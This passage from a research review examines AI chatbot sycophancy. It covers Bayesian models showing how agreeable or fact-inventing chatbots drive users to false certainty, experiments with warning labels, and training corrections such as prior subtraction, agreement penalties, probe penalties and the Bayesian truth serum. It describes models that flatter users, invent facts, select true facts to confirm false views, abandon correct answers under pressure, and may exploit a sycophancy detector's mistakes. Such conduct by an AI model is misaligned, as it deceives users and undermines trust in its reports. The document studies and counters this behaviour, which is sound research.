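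Suppose users give a claim a probability of 0.7, and each example supports the hypothesis that generated it 80 per cent of the time. Then 62 per cent of users receive an example that supports the claim and raise their probability to 0.90. The other 38 per cent receive a contrary example and lower theirs to 0.37. The average stays at 0.70 whether or not the claim is true. Fair examples would have moved it to 0.80 if the claim were true and 0.48 if it were false.

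If individual users keep asking, their beliefs move away from 0.70 until each is nearly certain of the claim or of its denial. Whether or not the claim is true, 70 per cent end up accepting it and 30 per cent end up rejecting it. Users who always stated the view they thought more likely would do worse when the claim was false, because their average belief in it would rise to 0.80 after a single exchange.

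Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of Wason's number puzzle. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. A chatbot running GPT-5.1 supplied the sets of numbers. Over three rounds, participants gave their best guess at the rule and rated how likely it was to be right from 0 to 100.

| How the chatbot chose the sets | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
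|---|---|---|
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot without instructions had much the same effect as the one told to confirm people's guesses. A set chosen to fit a guess would fit even if the guess were wrong, so it should not have made anyone more confident.

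The puzzle makes this result more likely because, as in Wason's version, the true rule is broader than the ones people tend to guess. The difference in how often people discovered the rule with confirming and contradicting sets was also small enough to be due to chance. The confidence figures are harder to compare because 16 per cent of the group with random sets gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2 per cent of those whose sets fitted their guesses.

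### Does knowing about the sycophancy protect the user?

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates longer conversations with users who do and don't suspect the chatbot of sycophancy. The user starts out giving each side of a question a 50 per cent chance of being right. In each of 100 rounds, the user voices an opinion, again with a probability that matches their belief in it, and the chatbot sees two new facts, each with a 60 per cent chance of pointing towards the truth. An impartial reply reports one of these facts at random. A sycophantic reply makes whatever claim best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, inventing a fact if necessary. The sycophancy rate is the share of replies that are sycophantic.

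Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each sycophancy rate and counted how often users became at least 99 per cent sure of the false answer. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. Among users who assumed the chatbot was impartial, it happened significantly more often at a rate of only 10 per cent, and in half of all conversations when every reply was sycophantic. A chatbot that invented facts at random, without regard to the user's opinion, misled these users less often.

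Banning invented facts helped but did not solve the problem, because the chatbot could still choose which true facts to report. When the user states the false view, a fact picked at random supports it 40 per cent of the time, but a chatbot choosing between two facts can find one that supports it 64 per cent of the time.

Informed users know how the chatbot works but not how often it is sycophantic, so they have to work out the rate and the answer together. They were misled far less often. When the chatbot could invent facts, their risk of being misled was still significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot at sycophancy rates from 10 to 50 per cent, but it declined at higher rates, where the flattery became obvious. When the chatbot could state only true facts, the risk was significantly higher at every rate from 20 per cent upwards, because selective use of true facts is harder to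 detect.

Informed users remain at risk because frequent agreement could mean either that the chatbot is sycophantic or that the user is right. But Bayes' rule limits how often they can be fooled. For a user who starts at even odds and has correct assumptions about the chatbot, the likelihood ratio in favour of the false answer has an expected value of 1 throughout the conversation. It can therefore reach 99 to 1 in at most one conversation in 99, averaged over the sycophancy rates the user thought possible. Knowing that the chatbot may be sycophantic protects an ideal reasoner a great deal, though Chandra and colleagues point out that even a very small increase in risk matters when a billion people use chatbots. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) describes a follow-up model by Gallacher in which the chatbot adjusts its sycophancy during the conversation according to the user's satisfaction,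 which leads users to false beliefs faster.

Real users seem to get less protection from a warning. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner slightly reduced their trust in the chatbot, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. It reduced their belief that they had been right by only 0.08 standard deviations, which could be chance, and did not reliably make them more willing to repair the relationship. The experiment can't rule out a small benefit, and who was right in a quarrel is a less clear-cut question than the ones Bayesian models describe. But these users discounted the agreement much less than they would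 have if they had treated it as uninformative.

A sycophantic chatbot can still improve decisions if it also tells people things they didn't know. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 tasks, such as investing money or forecasting the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. Even so, talking to it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together and made answers more accurate on tasks with a correct solution. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the outcome, 82 per cent expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

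When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot more sycophantic, the gap between supporting and opposing arguments grew to 59 points and most of the moderating effect disappeared. Choices were still no more polarised than among people who had no chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot still raised some arguments against people's leanings, whereas Batista and Griffiths' confirming chatbot gave people only examples that fitted their guesses. An impartial adviser would have raised opposing arguments more often, but as with the source that sometimes echoes the judge, their rarity was no reason to give them less weight.

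## Which corrections follow from the models?

Warnings do little to help users of a sycophantic assistant, so developers have good reason to remove the bias before release. They can remove some of it by calculation, without changing how raters work. For example, they can remove the raters' prior from the reward, penalize answers for agreeing with the user, or use a reward that doesn't depend on a judge's beliefs.

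### Subtracting the prior

If matching raters share a prior and an impression, a developer who knows p can subtract logit(p) from the learned difference in scores, which leaves L, the evidence. In the running example, where p is 0.8, subtracting 1.39 turns the false answer's lead of 0.39 points into a deficit of 1 point. If the starting policy agrees with the myth 30 per cent of the time, training at β = 1 after this correction lowers agreement to 14 per cent instead of raising it to 39 per cent.

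Subtraction doesn't leave the assistant without background beliefs, because the starting policy still acts as its prior. It removes only the raters' beliefs.

Any error in the estimate of logit(p) stays in the reward, and training multiplies it by β. A developer who thought the raters' prior was 0.55 would leave the false answer 0.19 points ahead, enough to produce 73 per cent agreement at β = 10.

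The right amount to subtract also depends on how raters choose. Threshold raters with independent impressions and d = 1 give the false answer a lead of 1.46 points, so subtracting 1.39 still leaves that answer slightly ahead. If the raters all share an impression too weak to overturn their prior, no calculation can recover the evidence from their labels, because the labels reflect only the prior.

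### Estimating the prior from the labels

A developer could ask raters for their priors, but most existing datasets contain only choices. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a now-standard method for learning about annotators from their choices alone. Their model gives each annotator a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often that person gives each label for each true answer. An algorithm guesses the true answers from the labels, then alternates between estimating the matrices from the guesses and improving the guesses with the matrices until the results settle.

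*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applied this to two preference datasets. In one, which had 227 annotators, the method classed 29 per cent of the pairs as ties and left them out of training, whereas a simple vote classed 12 per cent as ties. A Llama 3 model trained on the remaining pairs, with more weight on those where reliable annotators agreed, won 46.6 per cent of comparisons on a benchmark of difficult prompts, up from 43.7. Huang and colleagues did not test for sycophancy.

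The method could make things worse on popular misconceptions. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), its key assumption is that annotators' labels are independent given the true answer. A shared prior violates this. Suppose 25 threshold raters with a prior of 0.8 and d = 1 label each pair, with the two answers in random order. The popular answer almost always wins the vote, so the algorithm treats it as true and estimates that each rater is right 94 per cent of the time, when the real figure is 81 per cent. An expert who never made a mistake would choose the popular answer only 80 per cent of the time, and so would get the lowest reliability score in the group.

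Recording the labels differently solves this problem. If the developer marks which answer is the popular one, and records whether each rater chose it, the shared prior becomes part of the confusion matrix. As long as the raters' impressions are independent, their labels are too. These raters choose the popular answer 97 per cent of the time when it is true and 81 per cent when it is false. Let z(x) be the point on a standard normal curve with a share x of the curve below it. Then

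d = z(0.97) − z(0.81) = 1.88 − 0.88 = 1.00

logit(p) = d × (z(0.97) + z(0.81)) / 2 = 1.38

which gives back the prior of 0.8.

The algorithm finds two groups of questions, but the labels don't show in which group the popular answer is true. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains that researchers can resolve this by assuming that annotators choose the correct label most often, whichever label is correct. That assumption is wrong for these raters, who usually choose the popular answer even when it is false. Here researchers need only assume that raters choose the popular answer more often when it is true than when it is false.

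The method also needs several labels on each pair, and Huang and colleagues found very few public datasets that have them. For panels of AI judges, *CARE* (2026) instead proposes estimating true quality together with hidden factors that influence several judges at once. One version infers quality from the dominant pattern in the scores, so it might count a strong prior shared by all the judges as quality.

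### What subtraction discards

Subtracting the prior removes the influence of true beliefs along with that of false ones. Suppose that 80 per cent of the raters' beliefs are true, d = 1, and everyone gets the same impression from the text. A strongly optimised policy will then give the right answer to 81 per cent of questions if the prior stays in the reward, and to 69 per cent if the developer removes it.

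If impressions are independent and labels are plentiful, removing the prior is much better than leaving it in. Matching raters choose the popular answer 83 per cent of the time when it is true and 68 per cent when it is false. Subtracting logit(0.8) tests whether they chose it more than 80 per cent of the time, which identifies the true answer in both cases. If the prior is left in, the popular answer always scores higher, so the policy is right only on the 80 per cent of questions where that answer is true.

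### The smallest penalty that stops amplification

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that doesn't require knowing anyone's prior. When a prompt states a false belief, the trained policy must agree with it no more often than the starting policy did. Among the policies that satisfy this constraint, they choose the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary training would produce.

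The KL divergence between two policies has one part for how often they agree with the user and another for how they divide probability among the answers within each group. The closest permitted policy makes the second part zero by keeping the trained policy's proportions within each group. It lowers overall agreement only as far as it must. That means scaling down every agreeing answer by the same factor, which a developer can do by subtracting a constant λ from the reward of each one. The odds of agreeing are then

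odds before training × (m₁/m₀) × e^(−βλ)

where m₁ and m₀ are again the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers. These odds equal the starting odds when

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀)

If ordinary training would reduce agreement anyway, this formula gives a negative number and the penalty is zero. This is Shapira and colleagues' Theorem 6.

In the running example, m₁/m₀ is e^(0.39β), so the penalty is 0.39 points at every β and agreement returns to 30 per cent. The raters' evidence alone would have lowered it to 14 per cent at β = 1. But the penalty makes the two answers score the same, so the fact that everyone found the correction more convincing has no effect on training.

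Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt takes a lot of computation, and the penalties may not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that limits average agreement. This lets a fall in agreement on some prompts offset a rise on others. In the earlier mix of prompts, half with a reward gap of +0.39 and half with a gap of −1, average agreement falls at β = 1, so the penalty is zero even though agreement rises on half the prompts. At β = 10, a penalty of about 0.26 brings the average back to 30 per cent, with 60 per cent agreement on one half of the prompts and almost none on the other.

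Both versions apply only to prompts that the developer knows contain a false belief. Uncertain raters can't supply that knowledge, and a developer who had it might correct the labels instead. Later verification, which also reduces slant in news reports, could provide that knowledge for some claims but not all.

Penalising agreement on every prompt would require no such knowledge, but it would hurt users who are right. Suppose a user correctly doubts that muscle turns into fat. The same raters' prior now works against agreeing with the user, so the correct answer scores 0.39 points less than the myth. At β = 5, a policy that began by giving the correct answer 70 per cent of the time would end up giving it 25 per cent of the time. A further penalty of 0.39 for agreement would reduce that to 5 per cent. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that the pressure towards agreement in preference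 data is uneven, which is another reason why no uniform penalty would suit all prompts.

### Tests of penalties

Shapira and colleagues did not test their correction, but they cite an earlier experiment with a similar penalty. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, to recognise sycophantic answers from a reward model's internal activity. They scaled the probe's score to vary three quarters as much as the reward, then subtracted it from the reward. They then used best-of-N, with N up to 32, to select feedback on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike.

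A larger N made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion with the original reward, but less with the penalty. However, the feedback was on poems, which have no true verdict, so the test measured flattery rather than agreement with false claims. Papadatos and Freedman also warn that probes can be brittle, and Shapira and colleagues expect that a policy trained against any agreement detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

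Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, train a model without needing to know which beliefs are false. They compare its answer under pressure from the user with its answer to the same question and evidence without pressure. One of the five terms in their reward penalises agreement and hedging. To keep the model from simply refusing to change its answer, they also train it on opposite evidence for each question and reward it for following whichever evidence it receives. On a separate test, the model's tendency to adopt a wrong answer suggested in the prompt fell by up to 17 percentage points. However, this training would do little to correct a model that repeats a myth even without pressure.

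Penalties on individual answers can fail if no single answer looks sycophantic. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3 7B, an open model that learned directly from preference pairs. The rate at which it gave up correct answers under pressure rose from 12 per cent before this training to 32 per cent after it, although the data contained no overt examples of this behaviour. In about half of the pairs, a large model had written the preferred answer and a small model the rejected one. The large model gave way to users 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on those pairs with the preferences reversed reduced OLMo's rate to 0.6 per cent. Removing up to 60,000 suspect pairs made little difference.

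No human chose between the answers in those pairs, so a rater's prior can't explain the effect and subtracting one wouldn't help. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried several corrections on the same model in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. Filtering the data and penalising individual answers reduced sycophancy only by giving up the model's gains from preference training, much as training it less would have done.

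Fel and colleagues successfully used a different kind of penalty. They found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to sycophancy, and penalised the model for relying on that direction when preferring one answer to another. This kept sycophancy at its earlier level while preserving the gains on general benchmarks, and it also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. They tested only whether models gave way to users' objections, not whether models learned false beliefs from raters.

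### Paying for surprisingly common answers

The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, rewards an answer for being more common than people predicted. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, use it to train language models. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. The respondent's score is

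ln(actual share giving this answer / average predicted share) + prediction score

The average is a geometric mean. The prediction score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

Suppose everyone knows that either 80 or 40 per cent of people believe that muscle turns into fat, and considers both figures equally likely. People who believe it take their own belief as a sign that it is common, so they predict that 67 per cent of people share it. Those who don't believe it predict 50 per cent. If everyone else is honest and the group is large, the first part of the score has these expected values:

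| Respondent | Reports the myth | Reports the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the myth | +0.05 | −0.28 |
| Believes the correction | −0.19 | +0.11 |

Paying raters more when their answer is more common than raters predicted rewards honesty, because people expect others to underestimate how common their own view is. This works without anyone knowing the true answer, but a rater who believes a myth still earns more by reporting it. The noisy Bayesian rater already answers honestly, so these payments could counter politeness but would not change the effect of the rater's prior.

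The predictions can nevertheless reveal a shared prior. Prelec and co-authors later suggested choosing the answer that is more common than the crowd predicted. Suppose threshold raters have a prior of 0.8 and d = 1, and understand how the others choose. When the popular answer is false, they predict on average that 92 per cent will choose it, but only 81 per cent do. When it is true, they predict 94 per cent, and 97 per cent choose it. The rule therefore picks the true answer in both cases, even though most raters are wrong in the first. The developer doesn't need to know the prior, but has to collect predictions as well as labels.

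### Training a model with the truth serum

Mytsyk and colleagues replaced the crowd with 64 responses sampled from one model. Each prompt contained a true-or-false question and a user's opinion. Each response gave an answer and predicted what percentage of people would answer "true". They computed the reward from only these responses, without human preferences or known answers.

They assume that each response draws on the model's own belief about the question, but with some probability ignores that belief and follows the user. Under these assumptions, they prove that an honest response earns more on average than a sycophantic one if the group is large enough. A group that unanimously repeats the user's view and predicts this unanimity earns nothing. However, a group in which every response reports the opposite of the model's belief earns as much as an honest group, so the method depends on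 starting from a mostly honest model.

After training with the truth serum, the 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3 changed its answer to 4 per cent of the test questions when the user gave an opinion, down from 23 per cent. Its accuracy on questions with an opinion rose from 80 to 93 per cent. Training on examples with known answers reduced the rate of changed answers to 1 per cent with about one eightieth of the computation, so the truth serum makes sense mainly where known answers are scarce.

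The results were less consistent for other models. On the same questions, sycophancy barely changed in Qwen3 and Gemma 3, though Qwen3 was less sycophantic to begin with. In conversations where the user kept objecting, all five models tested held their position longer, and the improvement was statistically significant for three. Mytsyk and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

It is also unclear why the method works. Rewarding only the predictions reduced sycophancy nearly as much as using the full score, even though that part of the score doesn't depend on the response's own answer. Mytsyk and colleagues say their theory can't explain this. A related scheme with a stronger guarantee of honesty in small groups brought no significant improvement, while another with a weaker guarantee worked about as well as the truth serum. Both successful schemes give higher scores to rarer answers,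 and this may be why they discourage a model from following the user.

The truth serum rewards a model for reporting its beliefs, whether or not they are true. Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that this reward will preserve false beliefs, which would include any myth the model had already learned from its raters.
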